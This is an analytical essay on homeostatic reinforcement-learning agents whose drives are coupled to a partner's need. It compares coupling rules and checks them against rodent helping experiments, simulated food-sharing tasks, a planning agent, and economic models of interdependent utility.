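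The additive agent takes on part of the shortage because its own drive rises more steeply as its deficit grows. It stops where one more unit of deficit would add as much to its total drive in its own body as in its partner's. At w = 0.5, the partner's deficit is then twice its own. The joint-distance agent divides the shortage more evenly because fourth powers penalise one large deficit more heavily than squares do. The state-coupled agent overeats until its surplus offsets its partner's deficit in the drive calculation, which leaves the partner with a deficit twice the original shortage.

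The last row shows the effect of a simple correction, which Sanyal's model includes. Sanyal calculates each agent's shortfall separately, as its set point minus its energy, and replaces any negative result with zero. The felt deficit becomes

felt deficit = max(0, a) + w × max(0, b)

A surplus now contributes nothing, so it cannot cancel anyone's deficit. In the earlier example, a full agent that eats the spare unit still has a felt deficit of 1 and gets no reward. Giving the unit away still yields a reward of 0.75, so the agent helps.

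The drawback of this correction is that eating past the set point no longer raises the drive, so the agent isn't penalized for overeating when nobody else needs the food. Sanyal caps each agent's energy at 1, which limits the overeating. A designer who wants surpluses to count as harmful can instead add the sizes of the two deviations, |a| + w × |b|. Eating the spare unit then raises the felt deficit from 1 to 2 and gives a reward of −3.

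Neither correction makes a state-coupled agent share a shortage. Its drive depends only on the total a + wb, and when w is below 1, feeding itself reduces that total fastest. An agent with a deficit of at least 1 will therefore eat the next unit even if its partner is close to starving, and it gives food away only when its own need is small. With w = 1, its drive is the same however the agents divide the shortage, so one of them can bear all of it. Additive and joint-distance coupling avoid this because they apply the curve to each agent's deficit before adding the results.

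### Hungry mice and trapped cagemates

The rules make different predictions about how hunger affects help that doesn't use up the helper's food. In *Negative energy balance hinders prosocial helping behavior*, Pozo, Milà-Guasch and colleagues (2023) measured how long a free mouse took to release a cagemate trapped in a restrainer. About 42% of mice with unlimited food became helpers, meaning their release times fell. Their helping did not depend on being able to interact with the cagemate afterwards, and it was associated with changes in the stress hormone corticosterone that suggested emotional contagion.

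The researchers then repeated the test with mice that were short of energy or had an enhanced appetite. Long-term food restriction and type 2 diabetes both reduced helping. So did artificially activating the AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that promote hunger.

This pattern looks like joint-distance coupling. Additive coupling predicts no change if helping is free, and in the example above, state coupling predicts that hunger makes helping more rewarding. The AgRP result is especially useful because the neurons can create a sense of hunger without prolonged food restriction.

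But the match is weaker than it seems, because the two mice had different needs. The helper was hungry, while its cagemate was trapped and distressed. State coupling predicts a larger reward for helping only when the helper's own need is in the variable that the partner affects. The prediction changes if the partner's stress adds to the helper's stress and the helper's hunger is a separate variable in its drive function. When the partner's stress falls from 2 to 1, a well-fed helper that is otherwise calm gets a reward of 0.75. A helper with an energy deficit of 3 gets only 0.05, because its hunger reduces the reward for lowering stress. State coupling can therefore also explain why hungry mice help less.

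Additive coupling can also explain it if helping takes energy. Pozo and colleagues concluded that the decision to help was probably very demanding, since helpers had smaller swings in blood glucose and a higher ratio of ATP to ADP, a measure of available cellular energy, in the forebrain. Using a given amount of energy is more punishing for a hungry animal. If opening the restrainer uses 0.2 units of energy, the net reward for helping under additive coupling falls from 1.06 when the helper's own deficit is 1 to 0.26 when it is 3, and is negative when it is 4.

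Hunger may also make the helper less upset by its cagemate's distress. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* notes that greater activity in AgRP neurons reduces anxiety and increases risk-taking. Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016), in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, found that midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, impaired rats' helping. If AgRP neurons have a similar calming effect, hunger would reduce helping by lowering the coupling weight, even if the agent's own drive did not interfere with its partner's.

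A simpler possibility is that hungry mice search for food, which leaves them less time to work on a restrainer. Activating AgRP neurons greatly increases feeding, even in well-fed mice. In a similar experiment, hungry mice opened tubes containing food before they freed trapped mice.

The AgRP neurons also affect social behaviour in ways that have little to do with weighing one need against another. According to *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, hunger can make female mice aggressive towards pups, and this involves a connection from AgRP neurons to the medial preoptic area, another part of the hypothalamus. The same neurons influence many other behaviours through separate connections, so activating all the neurons at once could reduce helping through a route that none of the coupling rules describes.

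Pozo and colleagues also looked for a similar effect in people, using a large survey to estimate how long-term blood sugar control relates to charitable giving. Differences in income or general health could affect both. Experiments that made people hungry before asking them to share or cooperate have found little or no effect on generosity.

A better test of the coupling rules would give both animals the same need. For example, a hungry mouse with no food available for itself could press a lever that takes very little effort and feeds only its hungry cagemate. Varying the first mouse's hunger would then show whether its own need raises, lowers or does not affect the value of helping. The experimenter would still need to check that hunger did not change how well the first mouse noticed its cagemate's need or how distressed it became.

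### Coupling and the need for company

Some animals may help because they want company. In *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis*, Cressy, Jia and colleagues (2026) define *social homeostasis* as the regulation of social contact around a set point. In their account, the brain combines the amount and quality of contact into one value and compares it with the set point. Too little contact makes the animal seek others, and too much makes it withdraw. Small deviations have no effect, and the range an animal tolerates depends on its experience.

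Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, studied the need for company in female mice from six strains. They separated cagemates for up to five days, then reunited them. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent interacting with its cagemate, and an hour together satisfied the need built up over five days. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus was active during isolation and another during reunion. Mice avoided a chamber where the researchers stimulated the isolation neurons, which suggests that the need for company, like thirst, is unpleasant.

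The need depended mainly on touch. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider afterwards behaved as if they had been completely alone. Liu and colleagues also let isolated mice run 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth. These mice then sought less contact with their cagemates, while mice that ran through a bare tunnel sought as much contact as before. In a recording experiment, the cloth tunnel inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons.

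The need for company is one of the mouse's own variables, so the formalism treats it as another term in D_own. A partner matters only as a source of contact, much as a pellet matters as a source of energy. A cloth tunnel can therefore partly satisfy the need without benefiting another mouse.

A simulated agent that needs company can look helpful even if its internal state isn't coupled to its partner's. Suppose the agent's contact deficit is 2 and its partner is shut in a restrainer that prevents touch. If opening the restrainer restores contact, the agent gets a reward of 4, whether or not the partner was distressed. But if the agent can touch its partner through the bars, and the partner would run away once free, the agent gets more reward by keeping the restrainer closed. An agent coupled to its partner's distress would have a reason to open it in both cases.

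The need for company can also explain why hunger affects helping. If contact and energy are both variables in the agent's own drive function, hunger interferes with the need for contact and lowers the reward for opening the restrainer. This explanation needs no coupling, and the only finding by Pozo and colleagues that counts against it is that helping did not depend on later contact.

There is some direct evidence that hunger and the need for company compete. When Liu and colleagues stimulated the connection from the isolation neurons to the brain region containing the AgRP neurons, mice ate less. *Balancing acts*, a review of related circuits, describes other neurons that reduce eating in moderately hungry mice but not in very hungry ones. It suggests that these neurons help animals put off eating to pursue social opportunities.

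Researchers have long disagreed about whether rodents free trapped companions to gain contact with them. *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019) reported that rats trained to open a restrainer opened it more often and sooner when it held a cagemate than when it was empty. A need for company would also produce this result. The review *Why help others?* describes a stricter experiment in which the restrainer opened into a separate chamber, so the two rats could not meet afterwards. The free rats still released their companions.

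*The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* adds that rats release trapped partners only when the partners are stressed, and that they adjust how much food they give to the partner's need. A need for company doesn't explain why the partner's hunger matters. All three coupling rules do, because the same reduction in the partner's deficit lowers the agent's drive more when that deficit is larger. If the agent's own deficit is 1, reducing the partner's deficit from 3 to 2 instead of from 2 to 1 raises the reward from 1.5 to 2.5 under additive coupling, from 1.78 to 3.44 under joint-distance coupling and from 1.75 to 2.25 under state coupling.

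## Observing a partner's need and being moved by it

Under all three coupling rules, a partner's need changes the agent's own drive. In a simpler design, the agent observes how hungry its partner is, but this doesn't affect its drive. Yoshida and Man compared the two designs in simulations and found that agents helped only when the partner's need affected their own drive. They concluded that agents motivated by homeostasis need some form of coupling before they will help. This is true for the tasks they used, but in other tasks an uncoupled agent can have a reason to help.

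### Cognitive and affective empathy

In this literature, an agent has *cognitive empathy* if it receives its partner's internal state as information, much as it receives its own position. It has *affective empathy* if its own drive changes with its partner's internal state. A designer can build in either without the other.

Psychologists use the terms "cognitive empathy" and "affective empathy" more broadly. In *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale*, cognitive empathy includes recognising other people's feelings and taking their perspective, while affective empathy includes sharing those feelings and feeling concern for people in trouble. A simulated agent that receives its partner's energy level as a number doesn't have to recognise the partner's state.

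Many psychologists also require an awareness of whose feeling it is. According to *What is Sympathy?*, people with affective empathy feel what someone else feels but know that the feeling is the other person's. Without that awareness it is emotional contagion, as when a guest cheers up on arriving at a lively party. *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing* describes a model that makes the same distinction. A coupled agent's drive is a single number that doesn't record whose need raised it, so the agent's affective empathy is closer to contagion.

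The basic distinction does exist in people, though. People with psychopathy can often tell what others feel without sharing the feeling.

### When information has no value

Information is useful to an agent only if it can lead to a better choice. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this precise with diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. An observation has no value if it reveals nothing more about the reward once the agent's other observations and its chosen action are known. In one of their examples, a model that predicts students' grades has no incentive to use gender if gender has no bearing on grades.

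Their theorem covers a single decision, but a similar result holds for a long series of decisions. Dietterich defined a variable as irrelevant if it never influences the reward or any relevant variable, according to *Dynamic probabilistic logic models for effective abstractions in RL* (2021). Dietterich's paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, shows that an agent can work out the value of its actions without such variables.

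Let x be an uncoupled agent's own energy and surroundings, and let b be its partner's deficit. Suppose the reward depends only on x, and the next x depends only on the present x and the agent's action. The value of each action is then the same for every b, so the best action when the partner is starving is also the best when the partner is full. The agent might still use b to choose between equally good actions, but it gains nothing by doing so.

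This argument holds only if the partner's state does not enter the agent's reward and does not affect the agent's future. Cognitive empathy alone meets the first condition by definition, so whether it can lead to helping depends on the second.

### The food-sharing task

Yoshida and Man modelled their simplest task on Frans de Waal's experiments, in which brown capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One simulated agent, the Possessor, has food. The other, the Partner, has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is High or Low. High energy falls to Low with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and Low energy stays Low until the agent is fed. At every step the Possessor either eats, which makes its own energy High, or passes the food, which makes the Partner's energy High. A run lasts up to 2,000 steps but ends early if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

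The Possessor learned under four conditions, with 20 runs of each. In the "none" condition, it neither observed the Partner's energy nor had any coupling to it. In the "cognitive" condition, it observed the Partner's energy. In the "affective" condition, it didn't observe the Partner's energy, but its drive included the Partner's drive, weighted by w = 0.5. The "full" condition combined observation and coupling.

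Yoshida and Man point out that eating is always best for an uncoupled Possessor, because passing carries a risk of being Low at the next step. They don't calculate how large w has to be to change this, but looking one step ahead gives an answer if we assume that an agent that has just been fed is High at the next step. With the surprise-based drive described earlier, an agent's own drive is 2.94 higher at Low energy than at High.

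If the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low, eating keeps the Possessor High but leaves the Partner Low. Passing makes the Partner High but gives the Possessor a 10% chance of falling to Low. Passing therefore adds 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29 to the Possessor's expected drive and subtracts 2.94 from the Partner's. Passing is better if w × 2.94 is more than 0.29, so w must exceed 0.1. The other cases work the same way.

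| Possessor | Partner | Cost to the Possessor of passing | Benefit to the Partner | Passing pays if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.29 | 2.94 | 0.1 |
| High | High | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Low | Low | 2.94 | 2.94 | 1 |
| Low | High | 2.94 | 0.29 | 10 |

At w = 0.5, the Possessor should pass only when it is High and the Partner is Low. If it follows this rule, the Partner is Low about 9% of the time and the Possessor about 1%, and neither stays Low for long. If the Possessor always eats, the Partner starves after about 15 steps on average.

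The learned behaviour fits these calculations. In the "none" and "cognitive" conditions, the Possessor rarely passed food and the runs stayed short. In the "affective" and "full" conditions, both agents survived for a long time.

In the full condition, the Possessor learned to pass food mainly when the Partner was Low. In the affective condition, it passed food often, and Yoshida and Man suggest that it was supplying more than the Partner needed. A Possessor that can't observe the Partner has to act on the chance that the Partner is already Low. With w = 0.5, a High Possessor benefits from passing once that chance is above 11%. The chance is zero just after passing, 10% after the Possessor has eaten once, and 19% after it has eaten twice, so it should pass about every third step. A Possessor that can observe the Partner needs to pass on only about 9% of steps.

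So the information is useful only with coupling. The affective condition also shows that "being moved" can involve very little. The coupling only affects the reward during training, and the Possessor never receives any signal from the Partner. After training, the Possessor would keep passing food at much the same rate even if someone else had already fed the Partner.

### Two tasks with moving agents

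In the second task, the Partner sits at the left end of a row of five positions and the food is at the right end. The Possessor has to pick up food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy is now continuous with a set point of 0, and drive is the square of energy. Each agent uses 0.003 units of energy per step, a portion of food adds 0.1, and the run ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1.

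The Possessor has plenty of time to feed both agents, because a round trip takes ten steps and each agent uses only 0.03 units in that time. It still didn't learn to help in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions. It did help in the "affective" condition, but the Partner's drive varied a lot, probably because the Possessor fed the Partner without knowing how hungry it was.

The third task puts both agents in an open field where either can gather, eat and share food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move and depends on its partner for food. While both agents can move, each has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that drops its energy straight to −0.7. The run ends if either agent's energy falls below −1. Coupled agents learned to bring food to a stranded partner, but agents in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions did not.

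### Reading need from expressions

In all these experiments, the simulator gives the Possessor the Partner's true state. The 2025 paper adds a version in which the Possessor has to infer it. A fixed neural network turns each agent's energy into five numbers, which stand in for an emotional expression that the other agent can see. Both agents have the same network, on the assumption that members of a species express their states the same way.

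The Possessor knows its own energy as well as its own expression, so it can train a second network, the *self-decoder*, to work backwards from expression to energy. It then applies the self-decoder to the Partner's expression. Coupling uses the resulting estimate in place of the true state:

D = D_own + 0.5 × (estimated energy of the Partner)²

The table shows how many steps the agents survived in the five-position task after training, with 95% confidence intervals. In the cognitive and full conditions, the Possessor observed either the Partner's raw expression or the decoded energy.

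| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats reaches −1 after 333 steps, so the cognitive results are about what one would expect if the Possessor never helped. Training the decoder clearly improved survival in the full condition. In the affective condition, the intervals overlap so much that the benefit is uncertain.

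Surprisingly, even coupling through an untrained decoder worked. Yoshida and Man suspect that this is related to energy being continuous, since an untrained decoder didn't work in the food-sharing task. It may have worked because a random network's output often grows as its input moves away from zero. The square of that output would then act like a drive with an arbitrary weight, and reducing it would still tend to mean feeding the Partner.

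The method has two weak points. The Possessor would misread the Partner's hunger if the Partner expressed it differently than the Possessor does. The self-decoder also learns only from states the Possessor itself has been in, so a Possessor that always eats in time has few examples of starvation to learn from.

### Coupling in a planning agent

Sanyal tested the same distinction in a much smaller system that doesn't learn. The agent simulates each possible sequence of actions and picks the one that scores best for its own internal state. The partner's shortfall affects that state through a coupling weight, λ.

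In a one-step version of food sharing, the agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. If the agent eats the food, it ends at 0.79 and its partner at 0.19. If it passes the food, they end at 0.54 and 0.44. The agent eats if the coupling strength λ is below about 0.91 and passes if λ is higher. Observing the partner's energy without coupling does not change the agent's choice.

The threshold is far above the 0.1 calculated for Yoshida and Man's task, partly because Sanyal's agent is itself hungry. The paper also breaks down the score for passing minus the score for eating. Coupled distress is the agent's own shortfall plus λ times its partner's. The agent computes valence and arousal from this distress and from its prediction errors.

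| λ | Valence | Arousal | Coupled distress | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | +0.150 | −0.050 | −0.400 | Eat |
| 0.95 | −0.100 | +0.208 | −0.031 | +0.077 | Pass |

At λ = 0.95, passing the food scores worse than eating it on both valence and coupled distress. Distress counts against the score with a weight of 0.4, so the agent predicts about 0.08 more coupled distress if it passes the food than if it eats it. Passing scores higher overall only because of the arousal term, which favours passing even without coupling. Coupling does change the choice, mostly by shrinking the valence penalty, but relieving the most distress doesn't explain why this agent gives its food away.

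Sanyal's second task takes place in a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard in the middle. An uncoupled agent fetches the food and eats it. A coupled agent carries the food across the corridor and gives it to the partner at step 9 of 18. Helping lowers the agent's final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raises its partner's from 0.02 to 0.27. Sanyal counts any transfer that lifts the partner above its starting energy as a rescue, so a rescued partner can still be very hungry.

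Sanyal then damaged the coupling in two ways, by switching it off and by feeding it an incorrect value for the partner's energy. Either change stopped all helping in both tasks, while a sham change that left the coupling intact had no effect. The result with the incorrect value shows that the agent was responding to its partner's actual state and not just to an extra signal. Sanyal ran each condition under 64 random seeds, but nothing in the tasks is random, so the 64 runs of each condition were identical and count as one run.

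Coupling didn't always lead to helping. The corridor agent helped at every tested λ from 0.25 to 1 when the agents used little energy, but at no tested λ when their energy use was medium or high. An agent's failure to help therefore doesn't show that its coupling is too weak, because the task may be too hard for coupling to make a difference.

### Is coupling necessary?

Sanyal grants that setting λ to zero removes the only path by which the partner's state could affect the agent's score, so the agent that only observed its partner was certain not to help. Running it confirmed that the program worked as intended. Sanyal therefore limits the claim to this controller and allows that observation might support helping in richer systems.

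In Yoshida and Man's setup, the Partner's hunger does affect the Possessor's future, because the run ends if the Partner starves. But under the homeostatic reward, ending the run is worth the same as staying at the present drive forever. A Possessor that always eats is High when the run ends and can't do better than that, so the Partner's death leaves it no worse off.

If the Possessor instead received 1 point for every step of the run, it would have to keep the Partner alive to keep earning points. Observing the Partner's energy would then help it decide when to share, even without coupling. Sanyal avoided this complication by letting the agent's episode continue after its partner died.

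In the field task, an uncoupled agent is slightly better off not helping, even though it may one day need its partner to rescue it. Accidents happen only while both agents can move, so an agent is safe from them as long as its partner is stranded. If it leaves its partner to starve, the run ends about 300 steps later with the agent well fed and never having needed a rescue. The task is therefore not a better test of whether observation is enough, although it looks like one.

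For a fairer test, the survivor would have to live on alone and still be at risk. Even then, its first accident would be 2,000 steps away on average. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used, a reward just 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. Self-interested agents would need more frequent accidents or a higher discount factor before rescuing each other benefited them.

When a partner can respond, self-interested learners can cooperate. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed a repeated game in which each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. The players' rewards contain no term for the other's welfare, but each can see what both did in the last round. One stable strategy is to cooperate if both players did the same thing last time and to defect otherwise. A player who cheats saves c now but loses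 a round of mutual cooperation, worth b − c, in the next. Cooperation is therefore stable if γ(b − c) is greater than c, or

γ > c / (b − c)

A High Possessor that feeds a Low Partner gives up 0.29 to provide 2.94, so b is about ten times c. If two agents faced a trade that good every round and could respond to each other, any γ above 0.11 would be enough.

The players in that game observe each other's actions rather than each other's needs. *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) simulated something closer to need, based on a custom of the Maasai, herders in East Africa. Each of two herders starts with 70 animals and needs at least 64. A herder whose herd falls below 64 asks for help, and the other gives what it can without falling below 64 itself. When droughts or disease struck at random, herds survived longer under this rule than with no transfers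 or with loans. The model shows that responding to a partner's need can benefit both sides without any coupling, but because the herders followed fixed rules, it doesn't show that agents would learn to give. Giving was consistently better than not sharing only if herders met at least 80% of the requests they were able to meet.

Whether agents find such an arrangement also depends on how they train. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained self-interested agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Agents that met a wide mix of opponents learned to cooperate, while agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting. Yoshida and Man's field agents shared one network, so each trained only with a copy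 of itself. If agents trained this way failed to help, even in a task where helping would benefit the helper, that would be weak evidence that observing a partner's need can't lead to helping.

It is also unclear whether coupling explains why capuchins, the monkeys that inspired the food-sharing task, share food. The review *Reciprocity* reports that capuchins return food donations to the partner in the next compartment, which the simulated Partner cannot do. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* (Schino, Francesconi and Addessi, 2025) tested 15 capuchins. In each test, one monkey saw its partner either eat or get nothing, and then received apple that it could share. What it had seen did not affect how much it shared, although an earlier study had found that monkeys shared less after watching a partner eat. The monkeys mostly shared by letting food drop within the partner's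 reach. Capuchins may therefore share because they expect something back, or because they tolerate a neighbour who picks up scraps, and neither explanation requires coupling.

The simulations thus show that an agent that gains nothing from helping has no reason to help unless its partner's need somehow enters its objective, which is a narrower claim than necessity.

### Coupling or a welfare term?

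Sanyal argues that coupling is more than a relabelled social bonus, but the algebra doesn't fully support this. One part of the score is −0.4 times the coupled distress, which expands to

−0.4 × (own shortfall) − 0.4λ × (partner's shortfall)

The second term is a welfare term with a weight of 0.4λ. The partner's welfare also affects the score indirectly, because valence and arousal depend on the partner's shortfall.

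The damage experiments don't distinguish between the two descriptions. If a designer gave an agent an explicit bonus for its partner's welfare and then removed the bonus, helping would stop, just as it did when Sanyal switched off the coupling. Calculating the bonus from a false value for the partner's energy could also stop the helping.

Routing the partner's need through the agent's state can still matter in two ways. First, as already seen with state coupling, the partner's need changes how much the agent values its own food. Second, Sanyal's agent carries its internal variables over from one step to the next, so a partner's distress can keep affecting the agent after the partner has recovered. A designer could write an objective that reproduced both effects, but it would no longer be a simple sum of the two agents' welfare.

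When the coupling operates probably matters more in practice than whether it counts as a welfare term. Sanyal's agent uses the coupling every time it plans, so switching the coupling off stops the helping at once. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, the coupling shapes the reward during training, so if a designer removed it afterwards, the trained Possessor would keep sharing food until further training taught it to stop.

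## When two agents are coupled to each other

In most of the simulations so far, coupling runs one way. The Possessor's drive depends on the Partner's need, and the Partner makes no choices. If both agents have coupled drives, the designer has to decide what each agent responds to. It can respond to its partner's own drive, which measures only the partner's bodily deviations, or to its partner's total drive, which already includes a share of the first agent's. Responding to the total creates a loop in which each agent's drive raises the other's, and with strong coupling or several agents the drives can grow without limit.

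Yoshida and Man always couple an agent to its partner's own drive rather than to its total drive, and only their field task has two agents that both act and learn. The behaviour of total-drive coupling therefore has to be derived algebraically.

### Solving the loop

Let d_A and d_B be the two agents' own drives. With own-drive coupling, which is the additive rule applied in both directions, A's drive is d_A + w·d_B and B's is d_B + w·d_A. With total-drive coupling, the totals T_A and T_B depend on each other:

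T_A = d_A + w·T_B
T_B = d_B + w·T_A

Substituting the second line into the first gives T_A = d_A + w·d_B + w²·T_A, so

T_A = (d_A + w·d_B) / (1 − w²)

Suppose w = 0.5, A is at its set point, and B has a deficit of 2, which gives it a drive of 4 before coupling. Own-drive coupling gives A a drive of 2 and leaves B's at 4. Total-drive coupling gives A a drive of 2.67 and B a drive of 5.33. B's drive rises above 4 because B also responds to the distress that its hunger causes in A.

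The loop multiplies every reward by 1/(1 − w²), which is 1.33 here, but A still counts B's need half as much as its own. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so two agents with total-drive coupling should behave like two agents with own-drive coupling. The multiplier does matter if the designer adds a separate reward for some task. At w = 0.9 it is 5.26, so a fixed task reward would count for about a fifth as much relative to the agents' needs.

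The weights can also differ. If A puts a weight a on B's total and B puts a weight b on A's, then T_A = (d_A + a·d_B)/(1 − ab). How much A cares about B relative to itself depends only on a. B's concern for A changes the size of T_A but not that relative weight, because it feeds A's whole total back to A, with both needs in the same proportion as before. The online comment *Taking into account another's preferences* derives the same result and finds it suspicious, since it seems that B's feelings for A ought to matter.

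A designer can create this kind of loop by accident. In Yoshida and Man's decoding experiment, an agent's expression depends only on its energy, so a partner that reads the expression learns about the agent's own need. If the expression instead reflected the agent's overall distress, as an animal's face or posture might, the partner would respond to total drive.

### Three or more agents

With more agents, the loop changes behaviour as well as scale. Suppose N identical agents each add w times every other agent's total to their own drive. The solution is sensible only if

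w(N − 1) < 1

because each unit of distress in one agent produces w units in each of the N − 1 others. If these add up to less than one unit, the distress dies away as it circulates. At w = 0.5 with three agents, they add up to exactly one. Every new need then adds to a total that never shrinks, and the equations have no solution unless all three agents are at their set points.

Four agents at w = 0.5 have a solution, but it is absurd. Each agent's total is minus two-thirds of the sum of the other three agents' own drives, and it doesn't depend on the agent's own drive at all. An agent trained on this total would earn a reward of 2 whenever another agent's drive rose by 3.

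Below the limit, each agent counts every other agent's need at an effective weight of

w / (1 − (N − 2)w)

relative to its own. For two agents this is just w. For three agents with a nominal weight of 0.4, it is 0.67, because A responds to C's distress directly and also through B. The table shows what happens at w = 0.2 as the group grows.

| Agents | Effective weight on each other agent | Multiplier on the agent's own drive |
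|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| 6 | no solution | no solution |

The choice between own-drive and total-drive coupling can decide whether an agent helps. Suppose helping raises the helper's own drive by 1 and lowers another agent's by 2. With own-drive coupling at w = 0.4, the helper loses 1 and gains 0.8, so it doesn't help. With total-drive coupling among three agents, the same nominal weight has an effective value of 0.67, so the helper gains 1.33 and does help.

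A designer who wants an effective weight v can set w = v/(1 + (N − 2)v), which satisfies the stability condition for any v below 1. For ten agents and v = 0.5, w is 0.1. The designer has to change w whenever an agent joins or leaves.

Total-drive coupling also makes agents respond to others they know nothing about. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example with three people, two of whom care about each other, while the third cares about only one of them. In terms of drives, A and C are coupled to each other and B is coupled only to A. If every weight is 0.5, B's total drive is d_B + 0.67·d_A + 0.33·d_C. C's hunger therefore makes B worse off even if B has never met C and can't tell where the distress comes from.

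### Interdependent utility

Economists have studied the same equations for decades, with drive replaced by utility, a number for how well off a person is. In the 1970s, Gary Becker and others wrote about families whose members care about one another's utility. If a parent's utility depends on a child's, and the child's on the parent's, an economist has to solve for both together before working out what either wants.

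Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asked when such a system gives each person a single utility for every way of dividing goods. The answer uses matrices with a *dominant diagonal*, which here means that, after suitable rescaling, the combined effect of other people's utilities on each person's own is less than 1. This condition is w(N − 1) < 1 for N identical agents and ab < 1 for two agents with positive weights a and b. Heifetz and colleagues state that both weights must be below 1, but the definition they give allows rescaling, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 also satisfy the condition.

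*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) gives examples of what can go wrong when two people's utilities depend on each other. If each person's utility is 1 plus the other's, there is no solution, because each utility would have to be greater than the other. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, there are two solutions, one where both utilities are 0 and one where both are 1.

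The square-root example is more worrying with drives, because it describes two agents that have no needs and are either both calm or both distressed. The calm solution is also unstable. If one agent's drive rises to 0.01 and the two keep responding to each other, their successive responses are drives of 0.1, 0.32 and 0.56, approaching 1, and both agents stay distressed even though nothing is wrong with either of them.

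In Ray and Vohra's third example, which draws on the economists David Pearce and Bergstrom, each person's utility is their own consumption plus twice the other's utility. The equations have one solution, in which both people are better off when either consumes less. Pearce objected that people could not reach this solution by responding to each other step by step. If A loses one unit, B loses two, then A loses another four, and the losses keep growing.

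When two agents are coupled with a weight of 2, the result depends on how the program computes their drives. Suppose A is at its set point and B has a drive of 4. A program that uses the solved formula gives A a drive of −2.67, which would mean A is better off than if it had no needs, and rewards A when B gets hungrier. A program that updates the two drives in turn makes them grow without limit. Capping each drive at 10 stops the growth, but both agents can then stay at 10 even after B has eaten. While A stays at the cap, it gets no reward for feeding B, because feeding B doesn't lower A's drive.

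### When each wants the other to eat

Own-drive coupling has no loop, so the designer can use a weight of 2 without any of these problems, but the agents will be excessively generous. In the earlier example of a shared shortage of 3 units, an agent with w = 0.5 takes a deficit of 1 and leaves its partner with 2, so each wants more food than the other would give it. At w = 2, A would take the deficit of 2 and leave B with 1, and B would choose the reverse, so each would give the other more food than the other would take.

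In Yoshida and Man's tasks, passing food puts it directly into the partner's body, so an agent that passes food determines who eats it. If passing only hands the food over, the partner may hand it back instead of eating it. Each agent would rather eat than pass the food back and forth forever, but each does better if the other gives in first and eats.

Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989) contains two puzzles, one of which is about a couple in this sort of position. Romeo and Juliet are fond of both spaghetti and each other. Each has a "hedonimeter" on the abdomen and wears thin clothes, so presumably each can read how happy the other is.

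Heifetz and colleagues analyze a similar case in which two people divide a fixed amount of one good, and each gets utility equal to the logarithm of their share plus a weight times the other's utility. A person gains by giving some away if their weight on the other exceeds the other's share divided by their own. If both weights are 0.5, each person would ideally have two-thirds. Someone who has 80% is therefore glad to give some up, and the other is glad to take it. Once both shares are between one-third and two-thirds, each wants more.

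In this example, the loop is stable (ab is below 1) exactly when the shares that the two people want for themselves add up to more than the whole. At ab = 1 they agree on the division, and above 1 each tries to give the other more than the other wants. The same holds for the agents with squared deficits. Two agents with positive weights and a stable loop therefore still compete for scarce food, though one of them can be very generous. With weights of 2 and 0.4, the first person wants the second to have 67%, and the second wants 71%.

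### Coupled agents can still fail to cooperate

Ray and Vohra's main result proves that every equilibrium is efficient if people affect one another only through their utilities and the system is well behaved. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own action. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. This seems like good news for designers. The theorem holds for love, hate or any mixture of the two.

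It doesn't cover agents that feed each other, because passing food directly changes the partner's body. Heifetz and colleagues trace the inefficiency in earlier economic models of gift-giving and sharing between generations to the same kind of cause, in which either one person's action directly affects another or the common supply is limited.

In the earlier example of costly help, helping raises the helper's drive by 1 and lowers its partner's by 2. If two agents are coupled with w = 0.4, neither helps, because helping gives the helper a reward of −0.2. If both helped, each agent's drive would fall by 1, and each would get a reward of 1.4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and coupling removes it only if w is above 0.5, the cost of helping divided by the benefit. Total-drive coupling between two agents has the same threshold because it leaves their relative weights unchanged.

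### Delayed distress

The solved formula assumes that both totals settle instantly, but real agents would take time to sense each other's distress. Suppose each agent responds to its partner's total from one step earlier, with w = 0.5. When B's own drive jumps from 0 to 4, A's total over the next four steps is 2, 2, 2.5 and 2.5, approaching 2.67.

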